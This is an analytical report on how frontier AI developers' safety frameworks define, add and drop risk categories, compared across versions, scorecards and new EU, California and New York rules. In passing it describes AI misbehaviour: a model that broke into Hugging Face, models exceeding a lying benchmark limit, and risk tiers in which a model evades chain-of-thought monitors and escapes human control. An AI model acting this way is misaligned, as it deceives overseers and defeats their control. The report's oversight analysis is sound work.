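OpenAI's selection tests could also exclude newly noticed risks. The company tracks a risk only if it can identify a causal path to severe harm, and a tester who has just noticed something strange will seldom be able to supply one. A Research Category would be a sensible place for such a finding while people study it, provided that the company set a date for deciding what to do next. Otherwise the finding could stay there indefinitely.

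### Objections to an open-ended search

Searching for unknown risks need not be an unlimited duty, even though such a search, unlike a set of cyber tests, can never be finished. SaferAI asks companies to state and justify the amount of time, access and expertise they will provide, so a company could commit to a fixed effort before each major release. Stelling and colleagues add that the process could be as modest as a regular review of the research literature. SaferAI sets no minimum number of people or hours, so its graders would have to judge from each company's reasons whether the effort is enough.

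A search can also produce too many candidate risks. Reading the hundreds of entries in OpenAI's contest took time from work on known dangers. But a company doesn't have to track every risk it finds. The selection tests exist to reject weak candidates, and they would be more useful if applied to a wider range of them.

Auditing the results is harder. When a search finds nothing, it is hard to tell from outside whether the search was careful, and SaferAI's marks would not show the difference. The part of the criterion about outsiders helps somewhat, because a second team can find what the first one missed.

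Comparing the risks found by two independent teams would also give a rough estimate of how many both had missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. If one team finds ten risks and another finds eight, with four in common, the first team has found half of the second team's risks. It has therefore probably found about half of all the risks, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 14, leaving about six undiscovered. The real number would probably be higher, because some risks are hard for anyone to spot and people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. Even so, a small overlap would be a clear sign that the search should continue.

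Companies may also search for unknown risks without promising to, as Anthropic did in its red teaming in 2022. Stelling and colleagues admit that a company with strong internal practices but a thin framework may score too low, but they chose their criteria to cover practices they think companies should document publicly.

That is a reasonable rule for grading promises, but it makes a score of 0% weak evidence about what a company's staff do. A promise also doesn't prove that the company will keep it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

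Companies also have a legal reason to say little. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so a company might reasonably hesitate to promise a search whose success nobody can define. Stelling and colleagues answer that this legal risk is part of the accountability a framework should provide. A narrow promise would reduce the problem, because a company can prove that it gave eight outsiders three weeks with a model but not that it looked for every possible danger. The European Union's code of practice already includes a duty to do open-ended testing, so some developers may have to define such a promise anyway.

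It is harder to say how often a search would find something important. OpenAI's contest is some evidence that a search can, though the only evidence of how new the risks were is the company's own claim. Accidents and lawsuits, such as the break-in at Hugging Face and the families' cases over chatbots and self-harm, have exposed other gaps. Monitoring for misuse, one of the methods in OpenAI's 2023 plan, might have missed both, because neither danger came from a user trying to hurt someone else.

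## Tracking risks added or dropped between versions

Outsiders can track which risks a company adds to its framework or drops from it by comparing versions, as long as somebody has kept the old ones. A risk the company discovers should eventually appear in a later version, and a risk it gives up on should disappear. Comparing only the lists of risks can miss some changes, because a company can keep a risk on its list and still promise to do less about it.

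### How outsiders notice a change

Analysts usually start with METR's index. METR links to old versions of Anthropic's policy, and its main list has space for the date each company first published a framework and, for some companies, the date of the last update. A new date is a sign that something changed, but it doesn't show what. Readers can look for old text in archives such as AGORA, a database of AI governance documents that holds a copy of OpenAI's first framework, dated 18 December 2023.

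To compare two versions, a reader lines up the passages on each risk and marks the differences. A passage missing from its old place may have moved, so the reader also searches the rest of the new document. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI moved autonomous replication from its main categories to its Research Categories, but removed persuasion from the framework altogether. The reader then has to judge whether the new wording still requires the same things of the company.

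Software can flag changes between versions, but it can do little to judge which ones matter. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* tracks more than 9,000 provisions in the policies of 59 AI platforms, including safety frameworks, keeps the old versions and rates each change by importance. It rated an update to xAI's terms of service "high", and its summary of the update opens with a new company name and effective date. Those details might matter to a customer's lawyer, but they have no obvious bearing on which dangers xAI guards against.

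The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, runs the Seoul Tracker, which rates how well companies have kept the promises they made at the 2024 summit. According to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, it credited companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing model autonomy and deceptive alignment as well as weapons and hacking. Such assessments go out of date quickly, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reworked these categories.

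The Midas Project's other tracker, Watchtower, logs changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts recent entries into cases where companies evaded, ignored or changed their rules.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, a level at which its Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against misalignment. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that also showed long-range autonomy, which it says it has no robust way to evaluate. Zvi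 Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

OpenAI had not edited the framework, so comparing versions would have shown no change. But OpenAI interpreted the framework as making a safeguard for a Tracked Category depend on long-range autonomy, which is only a Research Category. Under that interpretation, the safeguard might not apply until OpenAI worked out how to measure long-range autonomy.

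Watchtower is useful for finding cases like this but unreliable for judging how common they are, because it collects changes and violations and leaves out commitments that companies quietly kept. Gallagher also uses the entries to argue that companies should not write their own standards.

### Five companies' lists of risks

The table gives the main changes that METR, SaferAI and other reviewers have identified in five companies' frameworks, along with changes the companies announced themselves. "Lower status" means that a company still names the risk but no longer sets a formal threshold for it.

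| Company and version | Date | Risk domains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version | December 2023 | Starting list: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy |
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | Dropped: persuasion. Lower status: nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, autonomous replication. Added for research only: sandbagging, undermining safeguards. Redefined: AI self-improvement, split off from model autonomy |
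| Anthropic, 1.0 | September 2023 | Starting list: biological weapons, cyber offence, automated AI research, autonomous replication |
| Anthropic, 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 to May 2025 | Dropped: autonomous replication as a named threat. Redefined: automated AI research, split into two thresholds |
| Anthropic, 3.0 to 3.4 | From February 2026 | Added: sabotage by its own models |
| Google DeepMind, 1.0 | May 2024 | Starting list: autonomy, biological weapons, cyber offence, AI research |
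| Google DeepMind, 2.0 | February 2025 | Added: deceptive alignment, as an exploratory section. Dropped: autonomy. Redefined: biological weapons, widened to CBRN |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | September 2025 | Added: harmful manipulation. Redefined: deceptive alignment, widened to misalignment; CBRN, cyber and AI research, with less specific thresholds |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | April 2026 | Redefined: misalignment, joined with AI research |
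| Meta, first version | February 2025 | Starting list: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons |
| Meta, revised version | April 2026 | Added: loss of control |
| xAI, draft | February 2025 | Starting list: malicious use, loss of control |
| xAI, full version | August 2025 | Redefined: loss of control, which gained a limit on lying |

The companies have mostly moved in the same direction on misalignment and loss of control, which all five now address in some form. They have diverged on manipulation, where Google DeepMind added a threshold five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework.

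A change in the number of domains a framework covers can depend on which categories an analyst counts. OpenAI's first version had four categories, and its second has three Tracked Categories and five Research Categories. The total falls by one if only Tracked Categories count, but doubles to eight if Research Categories count too. Both figures are correct, so a critic or a defender of OpenAI could choose the more convenient one.

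Anthropic revises its policy far more often than the others, with version 3.3 in May 2026 and another since, but most of these revisions did not add or remove a risk domain. Its change log includes edits that a list of domains would not show. For example, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, the ability to fully automate entry-level research and the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress, and set out the safeguards for each in more detail.

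### What Google DeepMind changed in version 3.0

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, so Stelling and colleagues could compare the old and new versions against the same criteria. For Google DeepMind they found these differences:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN threshold | Referred to dual-use scientific protocols and a self-replicating agent | Refers to "uplift in reference scenarios" |
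| Cyber threshold | Two separate thresholds with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
| AI research threshold | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Safety cases | Google DeepMind "will" update them through red teaming and new threat models | It "may" update them if monitoring makes this necessary |
| Monitoring after release | Four sources of evidence, including misuse incidents and continued testing | "Post-market monitoring" |
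| Comparison with rivals | No provision | The extra risk compared with competitors can help justify deployment |
| Oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

The change to the AI research threshold could matter a good deal. Suppose AI progress ran at 100 units a year from 2020 to 2024 and has now reached 200. The pace has doubled relative to those years, so the model responsible has met version 2.0's example. But if "historical rates" came to mean the two most recent years, and progress in those years averaged 160, the same model would have raised the pace by only a quarter. Google DeepMind has not said that it will move the baseline this way, but the new wording, unlike the old, would not make such a move visible.

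A threshold can lose detail without becoming weaker. The new CBRN threshold depends on how much additional harm a model would be expected to cause. That may be closer to what matters than a list of laboratory skills, since a model could have one of those skills without making an attack more likely. Outsiders can check a threshold like this only if they know the scenarios and how Google DeepMind estimates the harm.

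The other changes are harder to defend as improvements in measurement. Google DeepMind commits to less by writing "may" instead of "will", and nobody can ask a governance function about its decisions if the framework doesn't name it. The company could also now cite the provision on competitors to justify releasing a risky model.

SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's marks for defining thresholds and risk tolerance, for checking whether safeguards still work, and for its advisory and challenge functions. Over roughly the same period, the company's score for risk identification rose, partly because it had added manipulation as a risk domain. This was real progress in some respects, and the same version also made the rules on internal use stricter. But an analyst who only counted domains would have recorded an increase from four to five and missed what Google DeepMind had given up elsewhere.

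Analysts who scored the frameworks only once might have missed the weakening too. Even with the vaguer text, Google DeepMind scored 75% for monitoring its safeguards, the highest score any company received on that criterion.

### xAI's draft and its replacement

xAI's two versions also show gains and losses in the same revision. According to Gallagher, the February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version arrived six months after xAI's own deadline. The August version introduced xAI's 50% limit on lying, measured on a benchmark called MASK.

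Within a week of setting the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, over the limit. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. An analyst comparing only the framework's texts would therefore see the new threshold as better coverage of loss of control, but xAI's first use of it suggested that the company would decide case by case which models the threshold covered.

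xAI also weakened promises elsewhere in the framework. In the draft, it committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In the August version, Stelling and colleagues found only a statement that xAI may give vetted outside experts or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases became "we may notify", and "would" became "may" throughout much of the document.

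Because of these edits, xAI scored lower on outside checks of its safeguards and tests, involvement of external auditors, incident escalation and information sharing. SaferAI's comparison lists these criteria but does not give the size of each drop. xAI also described its risks more fully in the later version, and its risk identification score rose sharply.

### Learning or retreat

Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI clearly justified the weaker passages, and Stelling and colleagues argue that this leaves outsiders unable to interpret them. The new text could be identical whether a company learned that its original commitment was badly designed, simplified its public document while keeping or even strengthening its internal practice, or decided that the commitment was too expensive.

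Google DeepMind did not explain why it dropped "twice the 2020–2024 rate". Perhaps its researchers found that nobody could measure the pace of AI progress well enough to say when it had doubled. If the company had written this down, other researchers could have proposed a better measure, or pointed out that "historical rates" are no easier to measure. Instead, critics can suspect the company of avoiding a threshold it was about to reach, and it has no earlier statement to cite in its defence.

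A complete change log, listing what a company altered and why, would solve part of this problem. OpenAI attached a change log to its April 2025 framework as an appendix, but Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on it because it left changes out. Anthropic's record is better but has had a similar gap. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the tier of safeguards above ASL-3, by the time it had a model that needed ASL-3. In May 2025, it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without having publicly defined ASL-4.

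*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that when the newsletter Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic's main version history did not explicitly mention that the promise had been dropped. Anthropic disclosed the change only in a linked document with the edits marked up.

Stelling and colleagues think unexplained edits are especially troubling when they come shortly before an important release. Anthropic published version 2.2 eight days before it released Opus 4, which left outsiders little time to object to the new terms before the company applied them. A useful log would appear some weeks before a revision took effect and show, for each threshold the company weakened, how close its current models were to the old one.

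### Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic retreated further from its commitments than Google DeepMind or xAI did, and explained the change at length. Version 3.0 of its policy removed a promise to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level before the required safeguards were ready. According to GovAI, it also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting models from theft by capable state hackers. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

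Anthropic mainly argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers might overtake it, which it believes would make the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very costly slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But if he is right about the incentive, strict consequences can make a company's capability assessments less trustworthy, and a company with looser rules might report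 its models' capabilities more honestly.

Anyone could use this argument against any rule that costs a company money, and outside testing would reduce the pressure while keeping the rule. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that policies like Anthropic's would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", and Anthropic's explanation does little to refute their prediction.

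Critics disagreed about how much credit Anthropic deserved for its openness. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he considered it "higher integrity" to withdraw them officially than to break them silently later. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was less forgiving, arguing that the old promise had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because they could change the policy whenever they didn't. The commenter thought Anthropic should have told people at the time that the policy committed it to nothing.

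A promise that a company can revise still has some force if the company must revise it in public and answer for the change, as Anthropic did, but much less if the company can replace "will" with "may" and say nothing. Stelling and colleagues take the February revision as proof that a company can explain its changes. An explanation does not make the change a good one, but it gave Anthropic's critics specific claims to dispute, such as that a pause by one company would make the world less safe.

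Anthropic's third version also follows the same pattern as Google DeepMind's. The company expanded its list of risks, adding a threshold for sabotage, but promised less about what it would do if its safeguards were not ready.

### The case for living documents

Developers reply that frameworks have to change because AI is changing. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its policy as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. OpenAI points out that it wrote its first framework well before models approached their present abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

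The table of versions supports this argument. If the companies had never revised their frameworks, Google DeepMind's would still treat autonomy purely as a form of misuse, and Meta's would not cover loss of control. Reviewers asked for many of these additions. They object when a company weakens a promise without giving a reason, and a company can keep its framework up to date while recording why it made each change.

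OpenAI's next revision will be an important case because the company has given its reason in advance. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face break-in and the first warnings about Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes most of the framework as dating from December 2023, which understates how much OpenAI rearranged its categories in April 2025. Neither version led OpenAI to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what that model could do, a lesson that ought to change the framework.

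OpenAI does not seem to have published the new framework by early December. Its 1 September announcement that Astra had met the Critical threshold still linked to the April 2025 version. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. If OpenAI also organises the new framework by stage, outsiders will find it harder to tell which risks it has added or dropped, unless it publishes a list showing where each old category went.

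Until the new framework appears, analysts who compare only numbered versions would not notice if OpenAI relaxed the monitoring rules it announced in August.

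## Laws that fix a minimum list of risks

A company can drop a risk from its voluntary framework whenever it likes, but laws in Europe and California now also require it to address certain risks. The four on the European list are CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. SaferAI expects a chatbot developer to cover the same four, so a reviewer who criticizes a framework for omitting one can now cite a legal standard as well as a private one.

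### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's chapter on such risks appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code's list of risks doesn't directly bind companies that don't sign, but they must satisfy the Act in some other way. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the law firm Kennedys, the underlying duties date from 2 August 2025 and apply from August 2026, with some transitional arrangements.

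Signatories must identify the four specified risks. For each one, they write scenarios, test the model, estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be, and define risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For any other risk, a signatory can use a different kind of acceptance criterion if tiers don't suit it. The code allows no such exception for the four, so under the code's text a signatory can't name manipulation as a risk and postpone setting a threshold, as OpenAI does with its Research Categories.

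The code also sets out a process for finding other risks. Each signatory compiles a list from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on examples including public mental health, discrimination, privacy, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent. It must also take account of serious incidents, near misses and what it learns from monitoring released models.

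A risk that a signatory has considered then counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. For instance, a signatory has to consider the danger of a chatbot encouraging self-harm, because public mental health is among the examples, but it could then set that danger aside by arguing that much weaker models do the same damage. This test resembles OpenAI's requirement that a harm be "net new", but the company applying it did not write it.

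The code's requirement for open-ended testing is narrower than SaferAI's demand that companies search for unknown risks. Under the code, signatories do this testing as part of analysing a risk they have already identified, to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of a capability, or emergent properties. A tester studying cyber offence might well find something new, and the company would have to consider it when it next compiled its list of risks. But the code doesn't clearly require anyone to test a model without a listed risk in mind.

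### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies its framework rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The definition of catastrophic risk, given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), starts with the size of the harm: a model must materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

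- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

California's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful oversight, whereas most voluntary frameworks treat cyber offence mainly as misuse, with a criminal directing the model. The definition would cover a model that broke into a power grid by itself, but would seem not to cover a gang that used a model as an assistant at every step of such an attack. A framework could therefore satisfy the definition and still neglect the cyber risk that worries most developers, or address that risk without satisfying the definition.

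California's definition does not include manipulation. The law also excludes information that is already public in a similar form, and lawful federal government activity. If the American strike on the Iranian school was lawful, the definition would not cover it, whatever part Anthropic's model played.

SB 53 specifies which catastrophes a developer's framework must address, but lets the developer decide how dangerous a model must become before the framework triggers any action. The developer must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but the law does not set any itself or require one for each category.

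The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the definition almost word for word and adds no new risk domain. The main addition is that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. New York's procedural rules are stricter, requiring developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A repeated violation can cost up to $3 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

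### Two documents for each company

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded by writing a separate document for regulators and keeping their voluntary framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed in May 2026 and covers both California and the EU.

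The table compares these with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, and with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The entries for the Compliance Framework follow Anthropic's summary, which describes a tiered system for the categories it lists.

| Domain | Anthropic, voluntary | Anthropic, for regulators | OpenAI, voluntary | OpenAI, for regulators |
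|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Tiers | High and Critical | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Tiers | Research only | Named, no tiers of their own |
| Cyber offence | None | Tiers | High and Critical | Three tiers |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Tiers | Not covered | Named, no tiers |
| Loss of control | One threshold, for sabotage | Tiers | Research only | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
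| Automated AI research | One threshold | Not listed separately | High and Critical | Part of loss of control |

Neither company's voluntary framework covers all four European risks, but both companies' documents for regulators at least name them. The gain is larger at Anthropic, whose voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic's log of the four revisions since February 2026 records no attempt to add one. The policy has also narrowed on weapons, from CBRN as a whole in version 2.2 to only chemical and biological weapons in the current thresholds.

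The voluntary documents still cover automated AI research more fully than the legal ones. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly due to automation. The European code lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk, and names AI that creates or improves other AI as a possible cause of loss of control, but it does not make automated research a specified risk in its own right. California's definition does not mention automated research. The legal documents therefore leave out some of the most specific thresholds the two companies have written.

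### Tiers on paper

OpenAI's contents page lists harmful manipulation under "risk tiers", but the section contains no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on accounts and campaigns as much as on the model, but the code calls for measurable tiers for all four risks, including this one. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of the framework it maintains under the code, and the European AI Office, which is entitled to an unredacted copy, may have seen more.

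The tiers for loss of control fill a gap. At Tier 2, a model does the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably show whether the model is escaping human control. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for either ability. However, OpenAI may change these tiers substantially, and it doesn't list the safeguards each one calls for. Under the code, a framework should describe these safeguards at least in outline. In its public text, OpenAI promises only that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

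OpenAI's voluntary framework counts harm as severe if it causes thousands of deaths or more, while its legal framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths. For cyber offence, however, Tiers 2 and 3 of the legal framework repeat the voluntary framework's High and Critical capability thresholds almost exactly, even though a less capable model could presumably contribute to a smaller disaster. OpenAI added a Tier 1 below them for ordinary technical help, with no particular safeguard attached.

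### The companies' explanation

Both companies attribute the differences partly to how they define catastrophic risk. Anthropic writes in a footnote that its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves statutory definitions to other documents because it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because the framework is meant to advance the science and reflect the company's changing practices.

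This explains why two documents exist, but it only weakly explains some of the gaps between them. Anthropic could have left cyber offence out of its policy because an attack that kills 60 people is a disaster but doesn't destabilise the world. But OpenAI also uses a much higher bar than California's, and it still tracks cyber offence and found that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model that can break into many hardened critical systems by itself could plausibly meet Anthropic's definition too. Anthropic may have good reasons to think otherwise, perhaps because defenders get the same tools, as it suggested in version 2.2, but it doesn't give them in the footnote.

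The European list is a better explanation for why companies cover manipulation than any definition of catastrophe. When Anthropic announced its Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, it listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control. Its July 2026 summary adds harmful manipulation, which the European code requires and California has never required. This order fits Anthropic adding the risk because a regulator asked for it, though the first announcement may simply have left it out. Similarly, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its voluntary framework but included manipulation in the document it wrote for Europe.

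It matters which document covers a risk because different checks apply to each. California can fine a company that violates the framework it publishes under SB 53. Anthropic's voluntary policy requires Risk Reports with outside review, and Anthropic says these reports concentrate on the catastrophic risks in that policy. Anthropic's handling of cyber offence is therefore backed by law but may receive less outside review.

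Outside analysts seem to have written little about these pairs of documents. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of the Compliance Framework, which was defensible for version 2.2 of the policy but would be hard to defend for version 3.4 on coverage alone. The Future of Life Institute's summer index took account of both documents, and reviewers now have to do the same if they want to know which risks a company covers.

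### Which older complaints remain

The legal lists largely resolve the complaint that frameworks ignored misalignment. Both the European and the Californian lists include loss of control, and both laws cover more than released models. SB 53 requires developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Neither list sets a standard for how good the resulting safeguards must be.

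These laws only partly address the complaint that companies exclude risks without explaining why. A signatory to the EU code of practice has to work through a broad set of risks and report its process to the AI Office, so a regulator may learn why it left something out, but the public may not. California's law requires no explanation for leaving out a risk outside its definition, because it doesn't cover that risk.

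Developers will find it harder to weaken a framework that the law requires without comment. SB 53 requires them to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, and the European code calls for a log of how and why the text changed. Under such a rule, Google DeepMind would probably have had to explain some of the places where "will" became "may" in its framework in September 2025. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that the law would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Two months later it withdrew its promise to pause from its voluntary policy, openly and with reasons. A company with both documents can keep its most demanding promises in the voluntary one, which the law may not cover.

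These laws mostly don't change whether frameworks cover everyday harms. The European list of examples includes discrimination and mental health, but they count only if they pass the filter for advanced capabilities. California's law would cover them only if they met the single-incident threshold in one of the three listed ways, which rules out most harm from chatbots.

### Does a fixed list discourage a wider search?

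A fixed list could discourage companies from looking for other risks. Under the European code, each additional risk that a signatory identifies requires more scenarios, tests, estimates and acceptance criteria, and possibly more safeguards. A company that finds no risks beyond the four on the list avoids this extra work. So far, both Anthropic and OpenAI list exactly the four European categories in their documents for regulators. OpenAI says it has structured processes for identifying risks and consults academics, industry bodies and governments, but it doesn't name any risk that it considered and rejected.

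Two companies are too few to show much, and they may have searched properly and found nothing that passed the filter. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four similar categories, but by the time the code came out in July 2025, neither company's voluntary framework covered all four risks, so the list cannot have narrowed their coverage much. The larger worry is how smaller developers will use templates. METR has drafted an example framework around the same four categories, with room for others, and a smaller developer that copies such a template may fill in only those four. CSET called the European chapter a "minimum standard of practice" that might shape expectations worldwide. A minimum is useful for a company that would otherwise do less, but it doesn't encourage a company that already meets it to do more.

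How well a list of risks keeps up with AI development depends largely on who updates it. The chairs who drafted the European chapter asked for regular reviews, for example every two years. They also warned that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, and recommended a foresight unit to do it. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of which models and developers it covers every year, but the required review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law, starting with its first annual report in 2028.

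## How far the assessments can be trusted

Regulators have only begun to check frameworks, so most public judgements of them still come from a few private reviewers, who sometimes disagree. They differ most clearly on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, and noted that AI Lab Watch had given Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute, like AI Lab Watch, ranks Google DeepMind above Meta.

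### Why Meta and Google DeepMind swap places

SaferAI's researchers scored only the text of the frameworks, whereas AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, is mostly about what companies have done. Stein-Perlman lists actions a company could take against extreme risks and looks for public evidence that it has taken them. He weights each criterion by its importance for safety and how much it reveals about a company. The table uses the 13 July version of AI Lab Watch (2025), in which Google DeepMind scored 21%.

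| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
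| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| **Weighted score** | **100%** | **21%** | **5%** | **about 16** |

Nearly half of the gap comes from risk assessment, which covers the tests a company runs for dangerous abilities. Almost a quarter comes from safety research, including help for outside researchers. SaferAI gives no credit for either unless the company promises it in its framework. None of the seven categories measures which risks a framework covers.

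SaferAI's past ratings partly support this explanation. For its first ratings, in October 2024, SaferAI read everything a company had made public. Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta, according to Semafor. Meta moved ahead in July 2025, after SaferAI had narrowed its reading to frameworks. But Meta had published its first framework in February 2025, so the change of scope was not the only cause.

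The Future of Life Institute grades frameworks separately, which allows a closer comparison. In the July 2025 edition, both companies got a D+ for their frameworks, although Google DeepMind was two steps ahead overall. A year later, it was one step ahead on frameworks and still two steps ahead overall. The December 2025 edition was an exception, with Google DeepMind three steps ahead on both.

SaferAI also marks Google DeepMind down for the hedged language common in its framework, because outsiders can't examine a plan the company hasn't settled. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments. The institute's experts can also consider this hedging, but they don't have to.

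Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind also depends on SaferAI's weights. Meta scores higher on three of the four dimensions, but Google DeepMind is seven points ahead on the other, risk treatment. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and the others for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.6% to 21%. It would also lead if SaferAI had given it 50% instead of 10% for explaining its exclusions, a disputed mark, because its overall score would have risen by two points. The gap between these two companies is therefore too unreliable to rank them, but Anthropic, at 34%, is too far ahead of both for any single mark to close the gap.

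### Promises and conduct

SaferAI's scores may underrate a careful company with a thin framework and overrate a company that promises a lot and does little. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both risks, and add that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments for the sake of their reputation.

Google had promised at the Seoul summit to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which explains how a developer built and tested a model. It published a simplified six-page card three weeks later. Campos called this an "egregious failure", but a score based on the framework's text could not reflect it.

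xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyber offence. The final framework, published a month later, no longer contained them. Someone comparing the two texts would notice the deletion, but would also need the test results to see that a released model had already crossed the deleted thresholds.

A promise may be worth little even if the company keeps it. For example, a company can earn marks for committing to outside audits and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues say that detecting this would require internal documents, along with data on how well the safeguards work.

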